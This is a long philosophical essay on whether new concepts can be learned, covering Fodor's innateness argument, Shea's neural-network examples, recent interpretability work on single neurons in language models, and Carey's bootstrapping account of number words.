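A child who sees zebras records their shape, movement and markings, and associates these with a new internal symbol. The child also tends to assume that animals of one kind share a hidden nature that explains how they look. A horse might activate the symbol in poor light, but the child would take back the judgement on learning that the animal had the wrong nature. These two dispositions together form the symbol's sustaining mechanism, which connects it with zebras. Margolis and Laurence borrow Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence, on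 which the symbol gets its content from this connection. The stripes help to establish the connection without being part of what *zebra* means. Fodor noted that the ancient Greeks could think about stars while believing they were holes in the heavens.

The child never tests a hypothesis about what *zebra* applies to, so premise 2 is false if this process counts as learning. The process is much more like learning than like a blow to the head, since the same dispositions would have produced *giraffe* if the child had met giraffes. Margolis and Laurence decline to define learning, but they say that in typical cases the environment changes the learner through a system whose function is to respond in that way, and the content of the learner's experience is related to what the learner ends up knowing.

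This reply shows how a new representation can depend on old ones without being made from them. But the child starts with a great deal that has no counterpart in an untrained hidden layer, including ways of representing shapes and markings and an expectation about hidden natures.

### Representations built from mere information

Shea thinks this reply leaves a deeper assumption in place. Fodor assumed that any psychological process that produces a new representation must be explicable-by-content, meaning that the change makes sense as a rational step from what existing representations are about. This was a natural assumption because cognitive science had succeeded largely by explaining behaviour as a series of sensible transitions between representations, and anything outside this pattern seemed to belong to biology. But if every new representation must follow rationally from earlier ones,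 the earliest must be innate.

Shea rejects the assumption. A training algorithm can start from states that carry only correlational information and use that information to build a sustaining mechanism, which results in a state with content. The explanation involves only causes and correlations, and the network never infers the new content from existing content.

#### NETtalk

Shea's best-known example is NETtalk, the network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to turn written English into codes for speech sounds. The hidden-layer activations that each input produces can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each hidden unit.

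Before training, the connection weights were arbitrary. The points did not form groups that mattered for pronunciation, although their positions inevitably correlated with various properties of the text. After training, inputs pronounced as vowels produced points in one region and those pronounced as consonants produced points in another, and the output layer used this division to select a sound. Shea argues that, under both asymmetric dependence and infotel semantics, the hidden layer has no content before training and has the contents *vowel* and *consonant* afterwards.

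The input units represented text from the beginning, but Shea says they played only a causal role in fixing the new contents. The network used the information in the letters to connect a region of the hidden space with vowels, much as the child uses stripes to connect a symbol with zebras. It did not define a vowel as some complicated property of letter strings.

A defender of Fodor could argue that if NETtalk's output units could represent every speech sound from the start, "vowel" might be shorthand for a list of sounds that the network could already represent. This seems right about expressive power, and it makes NETtalk an imperfect example of learning a content that existing representations could not express. But it doesn't show that the network learned by testing hypotheses, because no part of it formed such a list and checked it against the evidence.

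Shea also mentions networks that learn without being given correct answers. A competitive network finds clusters among its inputs. An auto-associative network learns to reproduce its inputs, and can form a state that corresponds to the prototype of a category even if the prototype never appeared in training. Neither network has labelled outputs from which new content could come. However, it is harder to say what these states are for. NETtalk's division into vowels and consonants got its content by helping the network pronounce words, whereas a cluster that nothing uses may carry information without having content.

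#### The colour network

Shea uses Laakso and Cottrell's colour classifier to support the narrower point that each of its 96 input units represents something only as part of a group of eight. A group with the values 11010011, for example, represents a light reading of 211.

This is more convincing for some digits than for others. The last digit shows only whether the reading is odd or even, which is useless for classifying colours, but the first shows whether the reading is at least 128, which a network could use. Still, the programmers plainly intended the group of eight to stand for the reading, and a group can do so even if most of its members stand for nothing on their own. The example therefore shows how content can be distributed over units that have no content individually. It doesn't show how training produces that content, because the programmers chose the code.

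#### Learning to recognise a face

Shea's third case comes from developmental psychology. John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991 that infants learn to recognise faces through two systems. The first makes infants prefer face-like patterns within half an hour of birth. This preference keeps faces in view, which gives the second system many examples from which to learn how faces differ and what stays the same when a face turns or moves. Eventually the infant can recognise a particular person, whom Shea calls John.

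The infant needed the first system to select examples to learn from, but doesn't use it to recognise John. Even if that system represented faces from the start, as infotel semantics suggests, no rational step leads from *that's a face, look at it* to a representation of John.

Fodor could say that seeing John only triggered a representation the infant already had. Shea replies that it would then be an accident that the infant had to see John, rather than somebody else, to become able to recognise him. If the infant is learning, it has to see John because only light reflected from him carries the details of his face. Evolution may have supplied the newborn's preference, but it could not have supplied those details. The example is accurate only if Morton and Johnson were right about infants, but Shea's argument requires only that their theory coherently describe how new content could arise.

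### Units of development and vehicles of content

Shea uses these cases to give a third answer to Fodor's question about what representations are distributed over. He argues that they can be distributed over the things that explain their development, which need not be representations themselves. Fodor assumed that the same objects must both carry content and explain how the vehicles of that content developed, but Shea distinguishes the two. In the trained NETtalk network, the vehicles are patterns of activation across the hidden layer. The individual input and hidden units explain how those patterns developed, because training works on how each unit's activation correlates with other units and with the world.

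Fodor might object that this is his first option again, with units in place of neurons. Shea argues that statistical learning over the units is a psychological process and not just a description of the hardware. This defence depends heavily on what "psychological" means, but learning and implementation do explain different things. Knowing how the activations of a network's units correlate with the correct outputs helps predict which distinctions the network will draw, whereas knowing which chip it runs on does not.

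### What Fodor conceded and what he still denied

In 2008, Fodor strengthened his argument, though he softened its conclusion. He now held that people can't learn even a compound concept such as *green or triangular*. To test the hypothesis that certain things are green or triangular, a learner must be able to think of them that way, which requires already having the concept.

Margolis and Laurence answer the charge of circularity with the example of a dancer who is trying to memorise a Scottish country dance by watching it. She describes the steps to herself and corrects her mistakes until she realises that just one step is missing. She then has all the evidence she needs, but has not yet put the full sequence together. When she does, she forms a concept that she has already confirmed, so the process is not circular.

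Fodor also stopped claiming that whatever people don't learn must be innate, and allowed that there might be no innate concepts. He proposed that people first learn a stereotype, a statistical record of what the members of a category tend to be like. A brain process he called "subintentional and subcomputational" then produces the concept. He suggested that the brain might have attractors, states into which its activity tends to settle, and that a stereotype close enough to one of them would lead to the corresponding concept. He accepted that acquiring a concept as Margolis and Laurence describe involves no hypothesis testing, but he still denied that anyone *learns* the concept. On his view, people may learn the sustaining mechanism, but they merely acquire the resulting concept, and innate constraints explain why they acquire that one.

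This position is hard to reconcile with Fodor's argument. If learning requires hypothesis testing, that argument implies that nobody could learn a stereotype without already having it. If people learn stereotypes some other way, they might learn concepts the same way. Margolis and Laurence also point out that people from different cultures agree closely on the best examples of basic colours but draw the boundaries between colours in different places. They have much the same stereotypes but end up with different concepts, and a fixed process in the brain would not explain the difference.

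Fodor's later view is nevertheless close to Shea's, since both hold that the decisive step in acquiring a new representation is not a rational transition between contents. Fodor concluded that this step isn't learning, while Shea concluded that learning need not consist of such transitions. Part of this dispute is about the word "learning", and Shea's usage seems better, because it counts forming a representation of John after seeing him many times as learning, but not forming one after being hit on the head.

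The more serious disagreement is over what NETtalk acquired. Fodor could call its cluster of vowel states a stereotype, since it summarises the statistics of the inputs and no one has shown that it can combine with other representations to form thoughts. Shea doesn't separate concepts from other representations, on the grounds that Fodor's reasoning applies equally to both. NETtalk is enough to refute the general claim that new content always comes from old content, but it doesn't give an example of a learned *concept*. To meet Evans's generality constraint, the vowel state would also have to be usable in other thoughts, and NETtalk uses it only to pronounce words.

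### Degrees of possession

Rule and Piantadosi regard the arguments of Margolis and Laurence as some of the most successful so far, but think that most of them apply only to particular kinds of concept. In their own reply, they accept hypothesis testing but deny that hypotheses have to consist of concepts. A text file has internal structure because it is made of bits, even though it is not made of smaller text files. Similarly, *dachshund* could lack a definition in terms of other concepts and still consist of simpler computations that are not concepts. A learner could then build and test new arrangements of these computations, and premise 5 would no longer lead to innateness.

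They also question what it would mean for a mind to gain expressive power. They argue that a human mind with unlimited time and memory could carry out any computation, so it would have no expressive power left to gain. Real minds have limits, and learning can extend what they can express within those limits. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols, and some concept requires six. If it learns to treat two groups of three as units and gives each group its own symbol, it can express the concept with two symbols.

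The most useful part of their paper for neural networks is a measure of how far a system possesses a concept c:

degree of possession = T(c) − R(c)

T(c) is the total information needed to specify the concept, and R(c) is the part that the system must still get from its environment. Two word processors illustrate the difference. The text of *The Hobbit* contains about 587,000 bits of information. An ordinary word processor can display it only if someone types in nearly all of that information, so it hardly possesses the book. A second program could have 19 unlabelled buttons, each of which inserts one chapter. The user would only have to press them in the right order, which takes log₂(19!) bits, or about 57, because there are 19! possible orders. The second program possesses nearly the whole book, even though both can produce exactly the same texts.

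By this measure, an untrained image classifier barely has a dog detector. Some setting of its weights would detect dogs, just as some sequence of keystrokes would produce *The Hobbit*, but almost all the information needed to find that setting has to come from the training photographs.

The measure is how much information it takes to specify a state, and Rule and Piantadosi deliberately take no position on what gives the state its content. For example, the two engineers' networks perform the same computations, but infotel semantics assigns them different contents. So this reply explains how a structure can be new, but not what makes it about dogs.

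### Whether gradient descent tests hypotheses

Fodor's argument might still apply to neural networks if training is a form of hypothesis testing. Rule and Piantadosi explain why he would see it that way. A network's design determines which values its weights can take. Each complete setting of the weights is a hypothesis about how to get from inputs to outputs, and training uses data to move from worse hypotheses to better ones. Training adds no new hypotheses, because all the settings were available from the start.

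The mathematics of gradient descent, the usual training method, makes this description look strained. After each batch of examples, the algorithm changes every weight w by a small amount:

Δw = −η ∂L/∂w

L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η sets the size of the step. For a connection from unit i to unit j in a simple layered network, the rate for one example is:

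∂L/∂w = aᵢ δⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of the first unit, and δⱼ is the rate at which the error changes with the total input to the second. Over many examples, the weight therefore changes according to how aᵢ and δⱼ occur together. The algorithm does not use what either unit might represent. This is the sort of process Shea describes, in which existing states contribute the information they carry but not their content.

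The network also does not represent alternative settings of its weights. It has one setting at a time, and the algorithm computes which small change to that setting would reduce the error, without examining the others. The current setting can still be called a hypothesis that the next batch of examples tests, but in NETtalk it would be a hypothesis about how to pronounce text. Training never tests the proposition that a certain hidden state applies to vowels, so the network could learn to represent vowels without already representing them.

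Fodor could say that the network tests such hypotheses implicitly. Margolis and Laurence consider a similar reply about human learners and argue that it would undermine his case. His charge of circularity depends on the learner representing the concept before learning it, and a learner who tests a hypothesis only implicitly need not have represented the concept.

Fodor was right that a learning system has fixed limits. A network can't learn a function that no setting of its weights would compute, and the training algorithm doesn't usually rewrite itself. In 1950, Alan Turing asked how a machine that follows fixed rules could learn anything. He answered that the rules that change are less fundamental than the ones that stay the same. In a neural network, the algorithm stays the same and the weights change. A blank page doesn't already contain every book that could be written on it, and similarly,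 a representation isn't innate just because training could produce it.

### If single neurons have content

Shea's answer to the dilemma also relies on the claim that individual hidden units often represent nothing and only patterns across many units have content. Until recently, most researchers studying the inner workings of language models also considered single units a poor place to look for meaning. They called many units polysemantic because each seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few units stores unrelated features in overlapping patterns.

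Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, challenged this view in October 2026. Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron, or hidden unit, as separate "neuron poles". In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A famous neuron in an early image model seemed to respond to both cats and cars, but Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

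Other findings support this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with the artificial features that researchers extract using a second network. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model at each step, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which a second model used to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They still found some truly polysemantic neurons.

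*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model helps to produce the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron therefore has a single interpretable function, but that function concerns a name, and the neuron does not represent either John in the way that Shea's infant represents a person.

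Researchers still disagree. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still starts from the view that a neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports, from tests of 23 open models, that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number grew about twentyfold.

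If most neurons do have a single function, Shea's claim about single units becomes much less plausible for language models. A neuron that responds to one kind of thing, and that training shaped because its response improved predictions, is a good candidate for having content under infotel semantics. Shea did allow for networks in which single units represent something, and these results don't change what happened in NETtalk. Language models may also still have distributed vehicles outside their neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream (the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to) but not in the neurons.

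Shea's argument about development also works when vehicles aren't distributed. Suppose one neuron comes to represent dogs. That neuron is then both the vehicle of the content and one of the units that explain how the content developed, as Fodor assumed it must be. But the neuron represented nothing when its weights were random, and it acquired its content because its activation carried information that training could use. Content explains this change no better than it does when the vehicle is a pattern across a whole layer.

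The harder cases come later in training, when many neurons already have content. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The last step could be a rational move from an abbreviation to its meaning. Training could also have produced it just because the two expressions occur in similar contexts, so that responding to both improves predictions.

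Readable neurons also make the second half of Fodor's dilemma more relevant. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact in a model usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. The representation of a fact therefore seems to be distributed over other representations, which is unsurprising because a fact has parts. If a neuron for a single concept depends on other meaningful neurons in the same way, Shea's answer to the dilemma will not cover it, but Margolis and Laurence's answer for *zebra* still could. The earlier neurons might keep the new one connected to what it represents without defining it.

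## Carey's account of bootstrapping and the charge of circularity

NETtalk could use its vowel state only to pronounce words. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), the developmental psychologist Susan Carey set out to explain the harder case of how a learner who cannot yet think about exactly seven things, or about density, acquires a concept that works in all kinds of reasoning. She agrees with Fodor that people can't define most single-word concepts in simpler terms, but she denies that these concepts must therefore be innate.

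Some concepts, such as *kangaroo*, are easy to acquire because people already have a general concept of a kind of animal that the new one fits into. Other concepts take years, and many people never acquire them. Carey thinks that in the hard cases the learner has no prepared role for the new concept and has to build one. She calls this process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

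### Symbols first, meanings later

Carey, in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), describes a process with roughly three stages:

1. The learner memorises a set of symbols and the relations between them. At this point the symbols are placeholders, with little or no meaning beyond those relations.
2. The learner interprets some of the symbols, partially, with representations that are already available.
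3. The learner uses the symbols to model something in the world, and completes the interpretation by analogy, thought experiments, extreme cases and induction.

Density is an example of the third stage. Many schoolchildren have a single concept of heaviness that covers both weight and density, and they are confident that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. When a teacher gives them the formula density = weight / volume, those who understand division but lack the concepts of weight and density can read it only as "something equals something else divided by something".

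Carol Smith's curriculum teaches students what the formula means. Students who say that a grain of rice weighs 0 grams have to explain why fifty grains move the scale. Students then work with drawings of boxes of dots, in which the number of boxes represents volume, the number of dots represents weight, and the number of dots per box represents density. By moving between the drawings and real objects, they gradually learn to distinguish weight from density, which they had treated as one property.

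In *Beyond the building blocks model*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) doubt that all of Carey's examples involve the same process. She counts Kepler's supposition that something in the sun moves the planets as a placeholder. But Kepler fully understood that supposition, and its structure did little to guide the analogy he eventually found. With number words, in contrast, the order of the symbols does much to guide the analogy. Number is therefore the best test of the theory in its strict form, and has been the subject of most of the debate.

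### What infants have to start with

According to Carey, infants have two systems that deal with number, and early language provides a third.

The first, parallel individuation, keeps track of objects by giving each its own symbol in working memory. An infant who sees three crackers go into a bucket has a model like {cracker, cracker, cracker}. Nothing in the model stands for *three*. Number is implicit in what the system does, such as adding a symbol when a new object appears or matching the members of two models one to one. Infants can hold about three objects in such a model, and the limit later rises to about four.

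The second system represents the approximate size of a set. Newborns have it, and so do rats and pigeons. Its estimates become less precise as the number grows, with a standard deviation σ roughly proportional to the number n:

σ(n) ≈ w × n

If w were 0.2, for example, the standard deviation would be 0.4 for estimates of 2 and 2 for estimates of 10, so the estimates for sets of 10 and 11 would mostly overlap. The system can't represent exactly ten, or the difference of exactly one between ten and eleven.

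The third comes from grammar. Before the age of two, children begin to master words such as "a" and "some" and the distinction between singular and plural. Some languages also have special forms for two or three things, but none has a grammatical ending that means *exactly seven*.

Carey concludes that none of these systems can represent seven. She cites studies of the Pirahã, an Amazonian people who have no counting words, and of deaf people who grew up without a conventional sign language. Neither group showed signs of any number system beyond these three.

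### The give-N task

Psychologists measure what number words mean to a child mainly with the give-N task, which Karen Wynn introduced in 1990. The experimenter puts out a pile of toys and asks the child to give a puppet one of them, then two, three and so on. A child is a "two-knower" if they reliably give one toy for "one" and two for "two", but fail at "three" and don't give two toys for other number words.

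| Stage | Typical age | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting | Shortly after 2 | Says the number words in order while pointing at things one by one |
| One-knower | About 2 to 2½ | Gives one toy for "one" and a handful for any other number |
| Two-knower | About 2½ to 3¼ | Gives the right number for "one" and "two" only |
| Three- or four-knower | About 3 to 3½ | Gives the right number up to "three" or "four" |
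| Cardinal-principle knower | About 3½ to 4 | Counts out the right number for any word in the list |

The ages vary a good deal, and Carey's timetable is for middle-class American children. For a year and a half or more, a child may count six toys without a mistake and still grab a handful when someone asks for six. Carey calls children in this period subset-knowers, because they know the meanings of only some of the number words they can recite.

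The pattern seems to hold across tasks, so a child who is a two-knower when handing toys to a puppet is also a two-knower on other tasks. Subset-knowers also can't estimate the size of sets too large for the number words they understand, or say what number results when someone adds one thing to such a set. But the change may be less sudden than the table suggests. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, her reply to critics, Carey (2011) accepted new evidence that some subset-knowers already realise that later words refer to larger numbers, but she maintains that only cardinal-principle knowers understand that neighbouring words differ by exactly one.

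### From "next word" to "one more"

Carey, in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), sets out how she thinks children get there. The memorised list is the placeholder structure. At first "one, two, three, four" means no more to the child than "a, b, c, d" would. Separately, over many months, the child stores small models in long-term memory and attaches a word to each:

- "one": {i}
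- "two": {j, k}
- "three": {m, n, o}
- "four": {w, x, y, z}

The child applies "three" to any set whose members match the third model one to one. This uses only abilities that infants already have, together with long-term memory.

The child now has two separate uses for the same few words. Then comes what Carey calls a "suspicious coincidence". When a three-knower counts three toys, the last word of the count is the word the child would have used for that set anyway. The shared word prompts the child to line up the two structures. Each step along the list, from "one" to "two" or from "two" to "three", goes with one more thing in the set. The child generalises this to the whole list:

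size(next(word)) = size(word) + 1

Here size(word) is the number of things the word applies to. The formula is more general than anything the child knows. Carey thinks the child learns only that if you add one thing to a set and count again, the count ends one word later. The child does not yet have a general concept of an integer. About six months later, children connect the number words with approximate magnitudes, and some time after that they work out that there is no highest number.

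Elizabeth Spelke, whose commentary appeared with Carey's *Précis*, doubts that the list is so important. If children combined approximate magnitudes with the tracking of individual objects, they could learn that repeatedly adding one thing produces larger and larger sets, without relying on the order of the words. She cites evidence that children who have just been taught "four" confuse it more with nearby numbers, such as five, than with distant ones. She also questions whether people can use the order of a memorised list so easily. Most Americans can sing their national anthem, but few can say whether "stripes" comes before "gleaming" without running through it. Carey replies that children could learn from approximate magnitudes that later words mean *more*, but not that each means *exactly one more* than the word before. This reply works against magnitudes alone, but it is weaker against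 Spelke's proposal because object tracking does represent the addition of exactly one thing, at least up to three or four.

The most surprising evidence comes from Alex, an African grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg had trained for about thirty years. Alex could use the words "one" to "six" correctly for sets of objects. Pepperberg had taught him these words out of order, beginning with "three" and "four", and had never taught him to count. He then learned to call the written numerals 1 to 6 by the same words. When Pepperberg showed him two numerals in different colours and asked which was bigger, he could answer without further training.

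She next taught him names for the numerals 7 and 8, and then that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 is bigger than 7. Nobody had used those names for sets of seven or eight objects in front of him. When an experimenter first asked him how many treats were in a set of seven, he gave his word for seven. For a set of eight he said "seven" and immediately corrected himself. When asked which of several groups of blocks was the seven or the eight, he was right 11 times out of 12.

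The numerals 7 and 8 were placeholders for Alex, because he learned how they related to other numerals before he learned which sets they applied to. He was only one bird, and unusually well trained, but his performance suggests that a learner can complete this sort of inference without human language, a memorised count list or feedback about the new numbers.

### What anchors the process

In Carey's account, "seven" is connected to the world through the words "one" to "four", which apply to sets because the child can track real objects. Relations among placeholders could not make this connection by themselves, just as Harnad's Chinese dictionary could not teach a first language. The tracking system depends on what Carey calls innate input analysers, mechanisms that identify objects, agents and approximate numbers. By "innate" she means that they are not learned. Natural selection presumably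 established their connection with the things they identify, much as teleosemantic theories require.

Carey holds that the representations these analysers produce are already conceptual, so her account doesn't begin from non-conceptual states. Her reasons are that contents such as *object* or *goal* can't be expressed in terms of colours, shapes and movements, and that infants use these representations widely, for example to choose the bucket with more crackers.

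This differs from Evans's test for a concept, and Carey says that by "conceptual" she does not mean "language-like". She suspects that the early representations are more like pictures than sentences. Christopher Gauker objected that a picture-like symbol can't be a concept, because it can't serve as part of the thought *that is an object*. Tyler Burge argued that perception alone can represent objects, provided the perceiver can track them and anticipate where they will go. If Burge is right about infants, some of Carey's starting materials may be non-conceptual after all. They would still be representations, because an infant's model of two crackers can be wrong about how many crackers are in the bucket. The model also has a separate part for each cracker, so it doesn't fit Shea's definition of a non-conceptual representation.

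Carey also argues that some such starting point is unavoidable. Learning operates on representations, so the first episode of learning must use representations that were not learned. Jedediah Allen and Mark Bickhard objected that evolution must once have produced representations from things that represented nothing, and that perhaps the same process can also occur in an infant. Carey answered that representations whose origin is not learning are innate in her sense, so Allen and Bickhard had conceded her point.

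That answer depends on her definition of learning. If Shea is right that training can use correlational information that has no content, then learning doesn't have to start from representations. Human infants may well start with representations of objects anyway, and Carey has separate evidence for this. Newly hatched chicks represent objects, and human babies show several related expectations about hidden objects at about the same age, two months, although they have seen some of the relevant events thousands of times and others almost never.

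### The charge of circularity

Fodor argued that nobody can learn a concept by testing hypotheses that already contain it. Georges Rey, in *Innate and Learned* (2014), applies a similar objection to bootstrapping. He allows that analogies may cause children to begin using a concept, but argues that they do so only by presupposing the expressive power that Carey wants to explain. The child apparently needs to understand *one more* already to see that the next word is like one more thing, and needs the idea of a successor (the number that comes after any given number) to extend the pattern past four.

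Rey distinguishes the concepts a mind *possesses*, meaning those that could become available to it, from the concepts it *manifests*, meaning those it can use now. The give-N task provides evidence only about manifested concepts. Carey replies that this sense of possession is empty, because any concept that anyone acquires was potentially available beforehand.

She illustrates this with indigo buntings, birds that migrate by the stars. A nestling watches the night sky turn and stores the pattern of stars around the centre of rotation, which it later uses to find north. In a planetarium, researchers can make the sky turn around a different point, and the birds then treat that point as north. A bunting could therefore learn any of a huge number of star patterns. But the nestling has no list of candidates in its brain, and it doesn't choose a pattern by testing it against the others.

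The example is a good answer to the claim that whatever a system could learn must already be in it, but it doesn't settle the logical question. Mathematicians can define the whole numbers from small sets of basic ideas, and if infants have the right ones, they could in principle construct *seven* by combining them. Carey admits that she doesn't know what logical abilities infants have. If they have enough, she would give up the claim that learning to count increases expressive power, but she would still maintain that children don't in fact learn to count by constructing definitions. The second claim matters more for grounding because it concerns where the child's concept actually gets its connection to the world.

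#### Whether the analogy presupposes its conclusion

Carey also answers the narrower objection about the analogy. To notice that a set of three has one more member than a set of two, the child only has to compare small sets, which parallel individuation allows. This doesn't require the general idea of a successor, which covers infinitely many numbers.

In 2017, Jacob Beck generalised this defence. He argued that computational constraints guide the interpretation of placeholders. These are rules that a system follows in using its symbols, whether or not it represents the rules. The object-tracking system, for example, opens one symbol for each object it tracks, but it doesn't have to represent the principle *one symbol per object*. A learner can therefore be sensitive to a numerical pattern without having a concept of it, which removes the circularity. Beck's critics rightly point out that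 his account doesn't explain exactly how the constraints give a particular symbol its meaning, but this makes the account incomplete rather than circular.

Shea filled some of this gap in a commentary on Carey's book, where he argued that neither of the two main steps in the number case is explicable-by-content. At the first step, the child comes to associate the sound "one" with the infant's model {i} because the two tend to occur together. Both correlate with single things, the sound because adults use it for them and the model because of how object tracking works. At the second step, the child needs no hypothesis about *seven* to associate going on to the next word with adding one thing, since these two operations have regularly gone together for small sets.

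Carey sometimes suggests that placeholder symbols have thin content from the beginning, because of their relations to each other. Shea rejects this because, before the symbols connect with anything, there are only transitions between uninterpreted items, and contents that do not yet exist can't explain a change.

The behaviour of subset-knowers fits his view well. Suppose a two-knower counts seven toys correctly. The count ends on "seven", and it would have ended on a different word if there had been six or eight toys. The last word therefore carries correlational information about the number of toys long before the child knows what the word means. The child later learns to use this information, for example by stopping at "seven" when someone asks for seven toys. Memorising the list and pointing once at each toy don't require the concept *seven*, so the concept isn't among the things the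 child starts with. On infotel semantics, the word would then come to represent seven because its correlation with sets of seven explains why the child's use of it succeeds.

Shea's reply therefore succeeds against the charge of circularity, and it agrees with both Beck's and Carey's. But it raises a problem for Carey, who sometimes describes bootstrapping as forming analogies and noticing coincidences. If the important step is an association between operations, the child may be doing something less intelligent than that description suggests.

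#### Hybrid bootstrapping

Hybrid bootstrapping, a more recent defence, is an attempt to describe the middle stage of Carey's process in more detail. It draws on Nancy Nersessian's study of how James Clerk Maxwell developed the concept of an electromagnetic field. Maxwell first pictured magnetism as vortices in a fluid, then added small idle wheels between the vortices to account for electric currents, and finally made the vortices elastic to account for static electricity. Each model mixed features of machines or fluids with features of electromagnetism, and the final theory belonged to neither mechanics nor the earlier science of electricity.

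According to the proposal, a child similarly builds a model that merges two sources of information, draws conclusions from it, compares it with the thing to be understood, and changes it if the fit is poor. The child who becomes a one-knower, then a two-knower, and finally a cardinal-principle knower has gone through several such cycles. The proposal's defenders claim that this answers the charge of circularity, because a mixture of two domains can support inferences that neither supported alone.

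This is a useful description of Maxwell, who could compare his models with experimental results, but it is less convincing about children. A child who can't think about seven has no independent grasp of seven to compare a model with, so the comparison must rely on something else, such as the result of a count or a correction from an adult. And in the final cycle, the child adds the principle that the last word of a count gives the size of the set, which is what needs explaining. Hybrid bootstrapping divides Carey's process into clearer steps, but it doesn't yet provide a formal model of how the domains merge, and it still needs something like Beck's or Shea's answer to the circularity charge.

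### Deviant continuations of the number sequence

Even if the child doesn't need the concept in advance, the meanings of "one" to "four" don't determine what "five" means. Let k be a word's position in the list. The normal rule gives each word the size k, but this rule fits the first four words just as well:

size(k) = k + (k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4)

One alternative interpretation of the number words assigns the sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the first four words and 29 to "five". Rey suggested simpler alternatives, such as meanings that repeat in a cycle, or "five" as the proper name of a particular set. The difficulty of ruling out such interpretations is a version of Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman defined "grue" so that it applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green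 and grue, yet people expect the next one to be green.

Carey accepts that neither the child's conclusion nor Alex's follows from the evidence. What Alex had learned was compatible with 7 meaning any number above six. She thinks psychologists need to explain why learners make the inference, not prove that it is justified. Children are unlikely to take "five" as a name, because grammar has already taught them that number words behave like "some" and "many". The structures they line up also limit what they consider. In every case they have met, the next word on the list went with one more thing, and they don't search through all the mathematical rules that would fit.

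Carey adds, correctly, that every theory of inductive learning faces the same problem. Deviant continuations are therefore no special objection to bootstrapping, but this doesn't by itself explain why children get the right answer. Markus Pantsar's emphasis on culture helps explain it. Adults teach children a counting routine as well as a list, and the routine excludes the rule above, since a correct count of 29 toys doesn't end on "five". A child who tried out a strange meaning for "five" would soon run into trouble with other people. But counting tests only the numbers the child actually reaches, and a deviant rule could always begin beyond them, at a million for example. The remaining uncertainty is ordinary inductive uncertainty, which adults have too.

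### The two puzzles of Rips and Hespos

Lance Rips and Susan Hespos raised two further problems in their commentary. The first concerns Carey's claim that some new concepts cannot be translated into the learner's old ones. They asked why bootstrapping, if it is a computation that produces new concepts from old ones, isn't itself a translation. They would keep the view that bootstrapping is a computation and give up the claim that translation is impossible.

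Carey replied that translating a sentence means expressing it in a language one already has, as when someone translates "Je suis heureux" as "I am happy", whereas bootstrapping constructs a new language. This is a good reply, because a computation can turn one system into another that can express things the first could not, as when training turns random weights into a working network. Bootstrapping also draws on more than the child's old concepts, since the child learns the count list and the counting routine from other people.

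The second, harder puzzle is how Carey can distinguish changes of meaning from changes of belief. When someone learns that daisies cause hay fever, for example, a belief changes but the concept *daisy* stays the same. Carey holds that a concept's content has two parts: what it refers to, which depends on causal connections with the world, and some of its role in thinking. But bootstrapping changes that role dramatically, and it often has to change the causal connections too. Rips and Hespos objected that, in Carey's theory, the mental structures that direct a concept at its referent are themselves entangled with the person's other beliefs. If nothing separates these structures from those beliefs, a new belief might always change the concept's meaning.

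Carey answered that a concept's role in thinking doesn't determine everything, because social and causal history also helps fix reference. She proposed that the only part of this role that matters to content is what the concept inherits from the original placeholder structure, such as the place of "seven" between "six" and "eight". She conceded that any theory of this kind must explain how history and role work together, and hers doesn't explain it in general.

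The number case is easier than most. Counting connects "seven" with sets of seven regardless of what else the child believes about the number, such as that it is lucky, so the counting routine acts as a sustaining mechanism that is clearly distinct from those beliefs. It is hard to find an equally definite mechanism for *density* or *matter*, where the methods for applying the concept change along with the theory. The second puzzle therefore remains open for much of what Carey wanted to explain.

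### What an untrained network would need

A network with random weights has none of the resources that Carey gives to infants, so her theory can't apply to it before any training. Some training would first have to play the part she assigns to evolution and produce hidden states that represent things in the world. Shea's account allows this to happen without any concepts. For number, a state that tracked roughly how much was in an image would not be enough, because, like the approximate number system, it would never distinguish ten from eleven. The network would also need something that kept individual objects apart and could register when one more arrived.

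The placeholders are easier to supply. Carey's examples all use public symbols, such as spoken words or diagrams, but she agreed with Daniel Weiskopf that internal symbols would work in principle. She couldn't see why a learner would invent a whole structure of empty ones. A network that learns from text doesn't have to invent them, because the text contains the number words in order many times. The network also needs the same words to occur with actual things, so that "three" in the list and "three" applied to three objects have something in common. And its training must favour *one more* over the countless other rules that fit the small numbers.

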